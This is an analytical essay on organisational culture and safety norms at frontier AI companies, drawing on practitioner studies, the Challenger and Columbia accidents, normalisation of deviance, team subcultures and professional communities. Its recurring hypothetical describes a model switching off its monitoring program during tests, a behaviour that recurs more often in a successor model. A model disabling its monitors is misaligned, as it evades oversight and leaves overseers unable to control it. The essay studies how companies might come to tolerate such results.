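The study is clearly biased, since 21 of the 25 interviewees did ethics-related work and it mostly reports their side of each disagreement. Some of the product managers who turned them down may have had good reasons. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six acquaintances are far too few to generalise from, but their replies would be surprising if those teams had much influence.

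A few interviewees worked at companies that had started to require an impact assessment at the beginning of each project. If the assessment classed a product as a sensitive use, a committee had to approve it. Most people who had this process liked it, partly because it caught problems that a busy team might have missed.

### From volunteers to departments

Responsible AI work had even less support a few years earlier. In late 2019, Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations whose work touched on the subject (*Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, 2021). Eleven did this work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. Some volunteers found bias in models that were about to go into use, and in several cases their employer set up a full-time team only after seeing the results.

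Most organisations in the study by Rakova and colleagues acted only under outside pressure, usually from bad publicity or the law. Some interviewees therefore asked in meetings what would happen if the investigative news organisation ProPublica found out about a problem. A smaller number worked at organisations that had begun to review their systems in advance. When the researchers presented early results at a machine learning conference, workshop participants made several recommendations, including that people at different levels of a company should be able to veto a product.

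Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of how people in industry do responsible AI work. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. Each study had to include evidence from practitioners, usually interviews. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of this kind, so they know the field well but review it as insiders.

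More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies often give this work lower priority than other AI development. The complaint appears in the earliest studies and in those from 2025. Staff describe small teams, short deadlines and managers who push back when a check would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups seem to find it harder than large companies to set aside time and staff for the work.

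The three-quarters figure is the share of papers in which the problem comes up at all, not the share of companies that neglect responsible AI. Many of the studies also recruited similar people, mostly in the United States and Europe. But a complaint reported this often, over six years and in many different samples, is unlikely to come from a few unhappy employees.

The reviewers also found clear signs of improvement since 2023. In the earlier studies, a developer might test a model for bias on her own initiative, or a company might do so after a scandal. Many developers had never heard of the tools researchers showed them. Newer studies describe specialist jobs, steering committees, mandatory checklists and regular fairness tests, some starting while a team is still deciding what to build. Some companies include documentation in their performance targets, which addresses one of the barriers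 Ali and colleagues found.

The best evidence of change comes from Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought the field had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Most other comparisons over time used different people at each point, so the apparent change could partly reflect who took part. But Vaast's interviewees were describing attitudes, and people can change what they say about ethics faster than they change their products.

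A company can professionalise this work and still give it low priority, for example by hiring a fairness specialist and then giving her three days before a launch. In two recent studies in the review, practitioners said they had time only for superficial checks. Bromley and Powell would predict roughly this, with decoupling moving from the first form to the second as companies begin to do what their policies say.

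Deng and colleagues similarly worry about "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and paperwork that satisfy a regulator without changing its products. They compare it to what the legal scholar Lauren Edelman found after the United States passed anti-discrimination laws. Employers created human resources procedures, and courts came to accept them as evidence of good conduct, even where employers treated people much as before.

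It isn't clear how far this applies to frontier AI companies. Most of the studies covered older systems that make predictions, such as credit scores, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Safety staff there may have more power than the fairness specialists in these studies, since their findings can delay the release of a flagship model. They may also face more pressure, because a company could lose its lead with each week it waits.

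### Is "gap" the right word?

*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) argues that people work out what a principle means as they run into particular data, users and problems. An apparent gap between principles and practice may therefore reflect different ideas of what responsible conduct requires, rather than a company's failure to apply principles it had already settled.

One interview study covered 14 people who design or govern AI systems used against human trafficking. They disagreed about something as basic as privacy. Everyone in this field wants to reduce exploitation, so a lack of commitment can't explain the disagreement. One interviewee's organisation built a chatbot for people who might be in danger. It assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder, so the chatbot had no accounts, a quick-exit button, and sessions that reset after two hours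 of inactivity. Another interviewee, who worked on investigations, wanted to link as much data as possible to find victims and thought that strict privacy rules got in the way.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel identify four points where an ethical concern can get lost. The table gives an example of each from their interviews and applies it to our engineer.

| Where the concern gets lost | Anti-trafficking example | The late test result |
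|---|---|---|
| Noticing it | An investigator had almost nothing to say about the risk of profiling people by nationality | The engineer takes the result for a software glitch |
| Weighing it | An analyst put finding exploitation ahead of privacy | She thinks it matters, but less than the launch |
| Acting on it | A developer wanted to work closely with future users but had no resources or mandate to do so | She wants a delay but can't reach anyone who could order one |
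| Building it in | A new way of judging who is vulnerable saw little use | The company writes a new test for the behaviour but never runs it |

Each problem needs a different remedy. Training might help an engineer who doesn't recognise a warning sign, but it wouldn't help one who recognises it and can't reach the right person.

The objection is strong for vague principles. If a company promises to be fair and two teams understand fairness differently, it makes little sense to measure how far each falls short. The objection is weaker for specific rules. If a company promises to finish a test before release and then releases without it, there is a clear gap between policy and practice. Safety frameworks contain both kinds of statement, so researchers have to check how specific a commitment is before calling something a breach. The study is also small, relies on people's accounts of their own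 work, and concerns a field very different from frontier AI.

### The Challenger launch decision

Decoupling is a gap between a standard and what people do. But the standard itself can also shift, so that people may depart from the original while believing they still meet it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happened at NASA.

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal each joint, with the second as a backup for the first. Engineers had known for years that the rings sometimes got damaged in flight, and some had argued the night before against launching.

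After going through NASA's records on the Challenger launch and interviewing people involved, Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules but had gradually changed what they considered an acceptable risk. She had expected to find something like the obvious explanation, that managers under pressure broke the rules and gambled with the crew's lives.

The original design did not allow for any damage to the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one of them. Vaughan found that the people responsible for the joint dealt with this and later problems in much the same way:

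1. They found a sign of possible danger.
2. They officially acknowledged that the risk was higher than they had thought.
3. They reviewed the evidence, using tests and calculations to estimate how much damage a ring could take.
4. They officially accepted the risk, because the damage was within that limit and there was a second ring.
5. The shuttle flew and came back safely.

The safe return made the decision look right. When engineers next found damage, they could compare it with damage they had already accepted instead of with a design that allowed none. Each step was small and had an engineering argument behind it.

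In January 1985, a space shuttle launched after the coldest weather of any launch up to then, and hot gas blew past a rubber O-ring sealing a booster joint. Some engineers suspected that cold made the rubber too stiff to seal quickly, but they had little data. Later that year, after an O-ring in another joint had burned through, NASA placed a formal constraint on launches. Managers then waived it before each flight, as NASA's procedures allowed. An auditor comparing policy with practice could have found a signed waiver for every launch and concluded that everything was in order.

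The night before the *Challenger* launch, with temperatures forecast to fall below freezing, 34 people at three sites held a teleconference. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers pointed out that gas had also blown past a booster's sealing ring on a much warmer day, so the data did not clearly show that cold was the problem. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, overruled their engineers and recommended launching.

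Vaughan traced the norms behind this decision to three places, one of which was the work group, the NASA and Thiokol staff who dealt with the joint. Over several years, they had come to share the belief that the joint was an acceptable risk, and even the engineers who opposed the launch had earlier signed documents to that effect.

Other norms came from the organisation. NASA expected people to support their arguments with numbers, so an engineer's feeling that something was wrong had little influence. It also expected people to raise problems through the chain of command and keep to an ambitious flight schedule. NASA's top officials never heard about the teleconference, because the managers involved thought they had settled the issue at their own level.

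The engineering profession also contributed. Engineers learn that every complex machine carries some risk and that they have to decide with incomplete data. They also learn to work within budgets and schedules and to accept that managers have the final say. The Thiokol engineers argued hard but stopped once their managers had decided.

These three norms supported each other, so the decision shouldn't be attributed to any one of them. The study also shows that norms from outside a company don't always make its staff more cautious. Here, professional norms helped people accept a decision they thought was wrong.

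Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had opposed the launch, rejected this account and blamed managers for giving in to pressure from their customer. If managers knowingly took a chance, NASA could solve the problem by replacing them, but if Vaughan is right, the replacements would have learned to make the same kind of decision.

A later accident supports Vaughan's account. In 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth because foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Much of the staff had changed since the *Challenger* accident seventeen years earlier.

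### Four mechanisms in AI development

Suppose our engineer's team investigates her result and decides it is harmless because a second monitoring program was running. The company releases the model and nothing goes wrong. The next model switches off its monitor in thirty runs instead of a handful. The team already has a report explaining why this behavior is acceptable, so it may ask only whether thirty runs are much worse than a handful.

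Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies risk this kind of drift. They take four mechanisms from research on organisational failure and illustrate them with *Challenger*, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. At NASA, schedule pressure gradually shifted the burden of proof until engineers had to show that a launch was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues think that competition between AI companies, and between the United States and China, has had the same effect. Miles Brundage made a similar complaint about OpenAI's 2025 statement on safety. But their paper's evidence that the burden has already shifted across the industry, Barkett and colleagues' main claim here, is mostly general writing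 about AI races, and includes no records of release decisions.

False assurance from prior success means treating a lack of disasters as proof of safety. When a model passes its tests and causes no trouble after release, a company may gain confidence in both the model and the tests. This would be reasonable if the next model were much the same, but a more capable model can fail in ways the old tests don't cover. David Robinson has made essentially this criticism of OpenAI.

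Structural secrecy means that information fails to reach the people who need it, even though nobody is hiding it. Departments divide up the work, and each manager passes on only part of what they know. At Three Mile Island, operators had got used to handling small faults informally, so nobody put the warning signs together. In AI companies, the people who test a model, sell it and approve its release often sit in different departments. Barkett and colleagues mainly cite the public departures of safety researchers as evidence that this has caused harm. Those departures show that some staff felt ignored, but not where the information they had stopped being passed on.

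The last mechanism is weak independent oversight. Boeing employees did much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX on behalf of the regulator, whose managers sometimes overruled their own engineers. AI companies similarly write their own safety frameworks, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed. The result could be worse than at Boeing, because AI companies never had a strong regulator and so have no older, stricter standards to return to.

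If these mechanisms are at work, stricter enforcement of the existing rules won't help much, because safety practice can drift even when people follow them. Barkett and colleagues recommend giving safety staff the power to stop a release without going through the managers responsible for shipping it. They also want companies to answer safety objections in writing and to require new evidence of safety for each more capable model instead of relying on the last model's record.

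They admit that their argument is conceptual and doesn't show that normalisation of deviance is happening in AI companies. The departures and policy changes they mention would also fit companies that are learning as they go. They chose their three accidents because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases can't show how often organisations under similar pressure avoid disaster. They also accept that AI companies think and write about these dangers far more than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage.

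OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra over poor alignment results is some evidence against normalisation, since a company that had come to see such results as normal would hardly have cancelled the model over them. But the theory describes what happens while nothing seems to go wrong, and OpenAI had just had months of public incidents. NASA also became more careful after *Challenger*, before it came to accept the foam strikes as normal.

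Barkett and colleagues suggest testing their idea by comparing successive versions of companies' safety policies. It would suggest normalisation if the rules mostly loosen after a competitor releases something, and learning if they change in response to new safety findings. This test is hard to apply because frontier companies release models so often that almost any change, such as Anthropic's 2026 revision of its safety framework, will follow both a competitor's launch and some new finding.

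Internal records would provide a better test. A researcher could take one recurring problem, such as models that switch off their monitoring, and read every report a company wrote about it, as Vaughan did for the O-rings. If the later reports still judge the behaviour against the original standard, the company has probably kept its norm. If each one compares the behaviour only with what the last model did, the norm has started to change.

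## Teams and occupational groups inside the company

Teams may differ in how they report the same recurring problem. A security team might still treat a model switching off its monitor as a serious breach long after the product team has stopped worrying about it. It would then be misleading to say that the company as a whole had either kept or lost its norm.

A team or occupation has a subculture when its members share norms that differ from those of the rest of the organisation. Subcultures make it hard to generalise about "the culture of OpenAI", since most employees know a few teams well and the rest mainly by reputation.

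### Three views of culture

In *Cultures in Organizations* (1992), the organisational researcher Joanne Martin sorted studies of culture by how much agreement their authors expected to find:

- Integration: members of the organisation share the same assumptions.
- Differentiation: people agree within their own group, but the groups differ and sometimes clash.
- Fragmentation: much of the culture is ambiguous. People agree on one issue and disagree on the next, and are often unsure what they think.

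Suppose a researcher asks 200 employees of an AI company whether an unexplained test result should delay a release. If the integration view is right, nearly everyone gives the same answer. If differentiation is right, most testers might say yes and most product staff no. If fragmentation is right, the answers don't divide by team, and many people say it depends on the model or on who is asking for the delay.

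Martin thought that all three views fit most organisations to some extent, and that a researcher who uses only one will miss things. For example, a researcher looking for shared values may dismiss a dissenting team as an exception, while one looking for rival camps may overlook the people who don't belong to any.

### Operators, engineers and executives

Schein's account of company culture mostly describes what everyone shares. But he later argued in *Three Cultures of Management* that most organisations contain three occupational groups, each with its own culture, that don't understand each other very well.

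Operators do the organisation's daily work, for example in a cockpit or a nuclear plant's control room. They learn that rules never cover every situation, so they depend on trust, teamwork and constant communication. Their culture develops in the unit where they work.

Schein uses "engineers" broadly to mean the people who design the organisation's technology. These engineers like solutions that don't depend on human beings, and prefer to build safety into a system's design. On a flight landing in Seattle, Schein overheard two engineers agree that the plane didn't need its crew.

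Executives are the chief executive and their direct reports. They face similar problems in every industry, partly because of how capital markets work.

Schein traced two of these cultures, those of engineers and executives, to occupations outside the firm. Engineers share an education and ideas about what good work is with engineers everywhere, and chief executives have a lot in common with other chief executives. He thought this made both cultures harder to change than anything a single company taught its staff.

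In one of his examples, a product development team at a large car company learned to report design problems as soon as they appeared, instead of waiting until it had solutions. This helped because the problems affected each other. A change to the chassis could make the car heavier, which might require different tyres, which might make the car noisier. But senior managers saw problems piling up and concluded that the team was out of control. The team finished well ahead of schedule and at a much lower cost. The managers took credit for restoring order, and the company disbanded the team.

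Something similar could easily happen in an AI company. If testers start reporting every odd result, executives may see a sudden rise in problems and think that the model, or the team, has got worse. The testers would then have a reason to keep quiet about any result they couldn't yet explain, such as our engineer's.

Schein's categories only roughly fit AI companies. Staff who watch live models for misuse resemble operators, and researchers who design automatic monitors resemble engineers, but many people do both kinds of work. The magazine strategy+business noted that the names and descriptions of the three cultures are open to debate, and that the theory is mainly about the conflict among them. Schein relied on a few cases, so he could show that this conflict occurs but not how often.

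### How much work groups differ

Manufacturing provides better evidence that groups differ inside one company. Zohar and Luria (2005), in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, surveyed 3,952 production workers in 401 work groups at 36 small and medium-sized plants, which made metal, food, plastic and chemical products. The response rate was 88%.

Each worker answered two sets of 27 questions on a five-point scale, and Zohar and Luria kept 16 from each set for the scores. One set covered top management, including whether it acts quickly when it hears about a hazard. The other covered the worker's direct supervisor, including how often the supervisor talks about safety during the week. Over the next three months, observers checked each group seven times at random moments and recorded how much of its behaviour was safe. A safety inspector also audited each plant.

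Groups at the same plant differed almost as much as groups across the whole sample. The standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of the groups' scores was 0.72 points across all 401 groups and averaged 0.60 within a single plant. Some of this spread is noise, because the average group had only about ten people. Even so, a researcher who knew only someone's company would have had a poor idea of how seriously that person's supervisor took safety.

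The supervisor also seemed to influence people's behaviour more than top management did. Groups behaved more safely at plants where workers thought top management cared about safety, but this relationship disappeared once Zohar and Luria took each group's own score into account. They suggest this is because top management's rewards, such as a pay rise, are slow and uncertain, whereas a supervisor praises or criticises people every day.

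Supervisors can also be stricter than their company. Among the groups whose scores were furthest from their company's, 84% scored higher than the company. In a later study, *Group Leaders as Gatekeepers*, Zohar and Luria found that inspiring, "transformational" supervisors built a better safety climate in their groups even where the company's safety climate was poor.

Workers in the same group disagreed with each other too. Their answers about their supervisor had an average standard deviation of 0.88, which was larger than the spread between groups. So it would also be a mistake to treat each group as a small culture with one view of safety.

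Factory workers face familiar hazards that can injure them personally, so the results may not carry over to AI companies. The study also can't prove that supervisors caused the safer behaviour. But teams at an AI company may differ even more than the plants' groups did. Those groups differed less where the work was routine and covered by detailed procedures, because supervisors had less room to interpret company policy, and testing a new frontier model is not routine. Whether our engineer reports her result may depend much more on how her team lead reacted to the last odd result than on what the chief executive has said about safety.

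### When is a test finished?

Schein noticed that departments often use the same word for different things. "Marketing" means product development to an engineer and merchandising to a salesman. When people from different departments then disagree, they tend to blame each other's personalities. Departments in an AI company could have the same trouble with the word "tested".

The table gives a plausible standard for each of four teams. These are inferences from the teams' jobs, not survey results. A researcher could use them as a starting point for interviews.

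| Team | A test is finished when | A good reason to delay |
|---|---|---|
| Research | The result recurs and someone can explain it | The measurement may be wrong |
| Safety | People have tried hard to make the model misbehave and can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable | A failure that is rare now but could become serious in a more capable model |
| Security | The team has closed the weaknesses it knows about, though attackers will keep looking for others | A weakness that someone could exploit today |
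| Product | The model has passed the agreed checks by the agreed date | A fault that customers would notice, or a broken promise to them |

Our engineer's model switched off a monitoring program in a handful of runs and then stopped doing it. A researcher might say that this isn't a finding yet, because the behaviour doesn't recur. A safety specialist would reply that a model might do something dangerous only rarely. Someone from security would ask why the model had permission to switch off a monitor, and a product manager would ask whether this could happen on a customer's system.

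These are all sensible questions, and with more time the company could answer all four. If the release date arrives first, each team follows its own view of how to handle unanswered questions, and the product team will probably favor releasing.

### The groups inside OpenAI

OpenAI's internal divisions are better documented than those of other frontier companies, mainly because of the journalist Karen Hao. In November 2023, after the board briefly removed Altman, she and Charlie Warzel wrote in *The Atlantic* that this was the culmination of a struggle between the company's "two ideological extremes". As The Week's *How OpenAI went from an altruistic nonprofit to typical Big Tech startup* summarised it, one side shared Silicon Valley's optimism about technology and was excited about selling products quickly, while the other feared that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Tech Policy Press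 reported that the *Atlantic* article drew on interviews with ten current and former employees.

According to a summary on the unsigned blog Intelligibberish (2026), Hao's later book, *Empire of AI*, describes three groups. The exploratory research group pushed capabilities forward, the safety group tried to prevent catastrophes, and the startup group wanted to commercialise the technology as fast as possible. Hao has also reported that in 2019 Altman wrote to staff about the company's rival groups, three years before ChatGPT made the commercial side much stronger.

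The third group, exploratory researchers, shared the commercial staff's wish to move fast, but a researcher might happily spend a year on an idea no customer had asked for. Researchers could side with the safety staff on some questions, such as whether to rush out a product.

Safety staff also faced different problems depending on their team. Hao and Warzel reported that many members of the alignment team, which worked on making models follow instructions and avoid false or toxic answers, thought they had not done enough before the company launched GPT-4 in 2023. The team wanted more time before a release. The trust and safety staff, who dealt with misuse of the products, were struggling to keep up and needed more people.

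Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, described the division partly as one between generations, with newer product, sales and marketing staff on one side and earlier research and safety staff on the other. This makes it hard to tell whether people's norms came from their occupation or from when they joined, because OpenAI was a non-profit research laboratory in 2018 but the maker of ChatGPT by 2023. A researcher could separate the two by interviewing safety staff who joined recently and product staff who joined early.

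Hao's reporting is good evidence that groups at OpenAI disagreed about how fast to release models, but weaker evidence of how many people belonged to each group. Employees with strong views are more likely to talk to a journalist, and a story about a boardroom fight tends to feature the people who took sides. Such reporting could easily miss employees who agreed with the safety staff about one launch and the commercial staff about the next.

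### What happens when a safety team closes

In 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led the team, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Both leaders left in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team and, according to Fortune (2024), moved its remaining members into its broader research work. That August, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the staff who had focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left.

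The researchers who stayed may have been as worried about advanced AI as before. But in a new team of ten, one of them might be the only person alarmed by a particular result, and she would no longer have colleagues who expected her to speak up about it.

The former members could also teach the norm to their new teams. This is more likely if several of them move together. It is also more likely if one becomes a team lead, since Zohar and Luria found that supervisors matter a lot.

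OpenAI has continued to reorganise this work. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company disbanded its seven-member Mission Alignment team after 16 months and gave the members other jobs. Tech Brew, summarising the *New Yorker* investigation, wrote that OpenAI had closed most of its safety teams. OpenAI says it has large and growing teams working on safety. Both could be true, since a company can close named teams while hiring more safety staff elsewhere. Even then, each closure would have broken up a group of people who knew what to expect from each other.

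### Counting the safety staff

Outsiders don't know how many people at these companies work on safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI declined to give Olson (2026) a number for *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to estimate it. Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy, about 3.4% of the more than 11,000 employees at the four companies.

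According to the column, which Mint also published, Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people doing safety-related work, such as keeping models in line with human values, securing them, and preventing them from harming users' mental health. It counted generously, including people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and even participants in bug bounty schemes, which pay people for finding faults.

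The estimate could be too high because it includes bug bounty participants, many of whom are not employees, or too low because it misses people who do safety work without mentioning it online. It also depends heavily on what counts as safety work. Mentat's short commentary, *Safety's rounding error*, complained that nobody had defined what the figure measures. The commentary put about 200 of the 373 at OpenAI and only two or three at xAI.

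OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low, but again declined to give their own. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams' work and "not siloed into one function". In its view, Glass.ai's figure of 119 safety staff left out many people whose daily job is to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Google DeepMind also said that people across the company contributed to safety.

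The objection is reasonable in principle, because a security engineer who stops thieves from stealing a model reduces a serious risk, whatever her job title. But it is hard to give the companies much credit for this when they could have supplied a better number and chose not to.

Even an accurate headcount would be a poor guide to norms. Olson mentions that a core team of about a dozen people at DeepMind, which had a workforce of about 4,000, did most of the work on protein folding that won its chief executive a Nobel Prize. She uses the example to argue that technology companies get outsized attention for small humanitarian projects, but it also shows that a small team can achieve a lot. A team that size still can't attend every meeting where someone decides whether an odd result matters. If only one employee in thirty works on safety, the other twenty-nine will make most of those decisions.

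### One safety team or everyone's job?

The dispute over the Glass.ai figure is partly about whether a company should put safety specialists in their own team or make safety part of everyone's job.

A strict norm survives more easily in a separate team. Its members see each other every day, learn what the others expect and can have a manager who rewards them for finding problems. Zohar and Luria's results suggest that such a group could hold a higher standard than the company around it. The team can also report to someone who isn't responsible for the launch, which Barkett and colleagues recommend. If the company closes the team, outsiders may notice, as they did with Superalignment.

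When a company has a safety team, everyone else may stop thinking about safety. A product engineer who sees a model behave strangely may assume the safety team already knows, so the specialists may not hear about the problem until just before release. Other teams may also come to see the safety team as a faction whose objections they can predict and ignore.

When responsibility for safety is spread across teams, more people look for problems, including those who built the system, who know where it is likely to fail and can raise concerns early. If this works, each team comes to expect safe conduct from its own members, so a reorganisation does less damage to safety.

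But a norm that covers everyone is harder to establish. Each team lead will balance safety against other goals differently, so a company with forty teams could end up with forty standards for handling an unexplained result. A lone specialist on a product team depends on the product manager for promotion and may gradually adopt the team's view of when a test is finished. The norm can disappear without the company shutting anything down, and outsiders would have no way of noticing.

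Noticing problems works better when all staff do it, since no safety team can watch every run. The decision to delay a release is harder to leave to everybody, because most of the people involved will have spent months working towards the launch date. A company could therefore expect all staff to report odd results and give a separate team the authority to act on them. Writing down in advance which results must go to that team would also help. In the plants Zohar and Luria studied, groups differed least where detailed procedures were combined with clear priorities from top management.

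Anthropic's claim that safety is embedded across its teams can be checked without a headcount. A researcher could describe the late test result to engineers on product teams and ask what their closest colleagues would expect them to do. If safety is part of everyone's job, their answers should be much like those of the safety staff. If most say they would assume the safety team was handling it, the company has a safety subculture of perhaps 119 people.

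## Professional communities outside the company

When an engineer considers what her closest colleagues would expect her to do about an odd test result, she may think first of people at other companies who studied with her, reviewed her papers or worked with her in an earlier job.

### Staff who look beyond their employer

In *Native-View Paradigms* (1983), Kathleen Gregory used methods from anthropology to study technical staff in Silicon Valley. She wanted their own account of their working world because she thought research on company culture relied too much on management's. She found occupational cultures that spanned companies, so a software engineer could have more in common with software engineers at a rival than with marketing staff at their own company.

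Gregory argued that it is often misleading to picture a large company as a small society with one culture. Large companies change quickly, contain many different groups and get only part of their members' commitment. She suggested looking for "multiple, cross-cutting cultural contexts changing through time".

Her study is more than forty years old and was not about safety. But people in Silicon Valley changed jobs often, as AI researchers do now, and people who change jobs take their occupation's norms with them. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce most contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor.

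People differ in how much they care about outside opinion. In the 1950s, the sociologist Alvin Gouldner studied the staff of a small American college and identified a group he called "cosmopolitans", who are committed to their specialist skills, look to peers elsewhere for approval and have little loyalty to their employer. He contrasted them with "locals", who are loyal to the employer, less committed to a speciality and look for approval inside the organisation.

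Either type of engineer might report the unusual test result. A local might do it to protect the company's reputation, and a cosmopolitan because other testers would think badly of her if she didn't. Their behavior would probably differ more if a senior manager told them to drop the matter.

Gouldner treats the two outlooks as opposites. Patterson, in *Cosmopolitan-Local*, argues that they are independent, so a person can be strongly attached to both her profession and her workplace, or to neither. Patterson's view seems to fit AI companies better when they recruit people by promising to be careful. A safety researcher might be loyal to Anthropic because she thinks it serves her field's aims. A survey that made her choose between the company and the field would miss this.

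### Four kinds of outside community

Researchers use several terms for groups that cross company lines:

- A profession is an occupation that controls who may practise it and enforces a code of conduct.
- An occupational community is a group of people who do the same kind of work, identify with it and share standards across employers.
- An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, and a policy aim.
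- An epistemic culture is the set of practices by which a field produces and checks knowledge.

One person can belong to all four. A doctor who campaigns against smoking belongs to a profession because she has a medical licence. If most of her friends are doctors and she thinks of herself as a doctor even outside work, she also belongs to an occupational community. She and the researchers and officials she works with on tobacco control form an epistemic community, and her trust in randomised trials comes from medicine's epistemic culture.

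**Occupational communities.** In *Occupational Communities*, Van Maanen and Barley (1982) complained that organisational researchers would describe a car mechanic as an "employee" and so miss most of what his work meant to him. They define an occupational community as a group of people who consider themselves to be doing the same sort of work, draw part of their identity from it, judge each other by shared values and norms that extend beyond the job, and have overlapping work and social lives.

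The members of a professional community decide who belongs to it, so an official job title is a poor guide to membership. In Gloucester, Massachusetts, for example, traditional fishermen split into two groups that didn't work together or socialize. The title "AI researcher" could similarly cover several communities that have little to do with each other.

Van Maanen and Barley list three conditions that make people identify strongly with an occupation: danger, rare skills and responsibility for others. Frontier AI staff face little physical danger at work, but their skills are rare, and many safety researchers believe that other people's lives depend on what they do.

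Members of different professional communities also learn to notice different things. Police officers see signs of danger even on holiday, and a mechanic can recognize a misfiring cylinder from a noise that the car's owner merely finds strange. For the same reason, a software engineer and a security specialist may disagree about whether an odd test result is a warning sign.

An occupational community can therefore explain behaviour that managers see as disobedience. As Van Maanen and Barley put it, conduct that is deviant for the organisation may be correct for the occupation. An engineer who refuses to sign off a test may be breaking her company's norms by following her occupation's. A strict hierarchy doesn't prevent this. *Identity work and control in occupational communities* (Van Maanen, 2010) takes its examples from American street police, who have a strong occupational identity despite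 working in large, quasi-military organisations.

The political scientist Peter Haas popularised the idea of **epistemic communities** to explain how governments come to agree on technical problems such as the hole in the ozone layer. Governments are often unsure even what their own interests are in such problems. After a crisis, they may turn to experts, who explain the causes and suggest policies.

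In *Introduction*, Haas (1992) requires members of an epistemic community to share values, beliefs about causes, tests of what counts as valid knowledge, and a policy aim. Members of a profession or an academic discipline, by contrast, may agree about causes but not about values. Economists as a whole are a profession, for example, while Keynesian economists may be an epistemic community. An interest group shares values and aims but not necessarily beliefs about causes. Haas also expected members of an epistemic community, unlike interest groups, to withdraw from a policy debate if new evidence undermined their beliefs about causes.

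That expectation is demanding, since experts have careers and reputations invested in their theories. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that most research on the idea had looked only at groups of scientists. Haas was writing about states, so applying his theory to companies extends it. Still, an AI company that has just had an embarrassing incident is in much the same position as a government after an environmental disaster. It may not know what went wrong or what it should want, and outside experts can influence what it decides about both.

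The AI safety community comes closer to fitting Haas's definition than machine learning researchers as a whole, who don't fit it because they disagree about how dangerous AI is and what to do about it.

The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina compared particle physicists with molecular biologists in *Epistemic Cultures* (1999). The physicists worked in huge collaborations and spent much of their time studying their own detector, including its errors and limits. The biologists mostly worked at their own benches. When a procedure failed, they often tried variations until one worked, without finding out why the first had failed.

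Both approaches suit their subjects, but they would lead people to treat the late test result differently. Someone with the physicists' habits would want to know what in the model or the test produced it, while someone with the biologists' habits might change the setup, see the problem disappear and move on. The second person would have learned to treat unexplained failures as normal, so she wouldn't be hiding anything or breaking a norm of her field.

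### Is AI development a profession?

A profession in the full sense gives its members some power to resist an employer. The table compares frontier AI development with civil engineering and medicine, as the United States regulates them.

| Test | Civil engineering | Medicine | Frontier AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | An engineer needs one to approve plans for public works | A doctor needs one to treat patients | None, so companies choose whom to hire |
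| Enforceable code | State boards enforce rules of conduct | State boards enforce rules of conduct | Voluntary societies publish codes that bind only their members |
| Duty above the employer | Public safety comes first | The patient comes first | Some codes put the public good first, but staff need not sign them |
| Power to expel | A board can take away the licence | A board can take away the licence | A society can expel a member, who can keep working |

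Licensing makes the biggest practical difference. In 1981, two suspended walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. Missouri later revoked the licences of two engineers responsible for the structural design. An engineer who remembers this has a good reason to refuse an unsafe shortcut, and her employer can't replace her with someone unlicensed, because the plans need a licensed engineer's seal.

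AI developers have no professional body that they must join in order to work. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large international society for computing, has a code of ethics that treats the public good as the primary consideration, but a developer can spend her career at a frontier company without joining. If she refused to approve a release, the company could ask someone else to approve it.

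Licensing has limits even in engineering. Many American states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers, so plenty of people who design dangerous machines don't need a licence. The *Challenger* case also showed that engineers can learn from professional norms to accept a manager's final decision. An AI licence would help our engineer only if its norms required her to resist.

Van Maanen and Barley argue that occupations differ mainly in how much control their members have over who may join and how to assess the work, so professions are not a wholly separate kind of occupation. Doctors have won a lot of control over both. AI researchers have some say over how to assess research, through peer review and reputation, but none over who may work at a company.

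Control can also vary with seniority. Van Maanen and Barley note that senior accountants in business corporations often have much freedom to follow their occupation's standards, while junior ones may spend their days on bookkeeping they look down on. A famous AI researcher can probably insist on her own standards for a test because other companies would like to hire her, but a junior tester at the same company may have to use the company's checklist.

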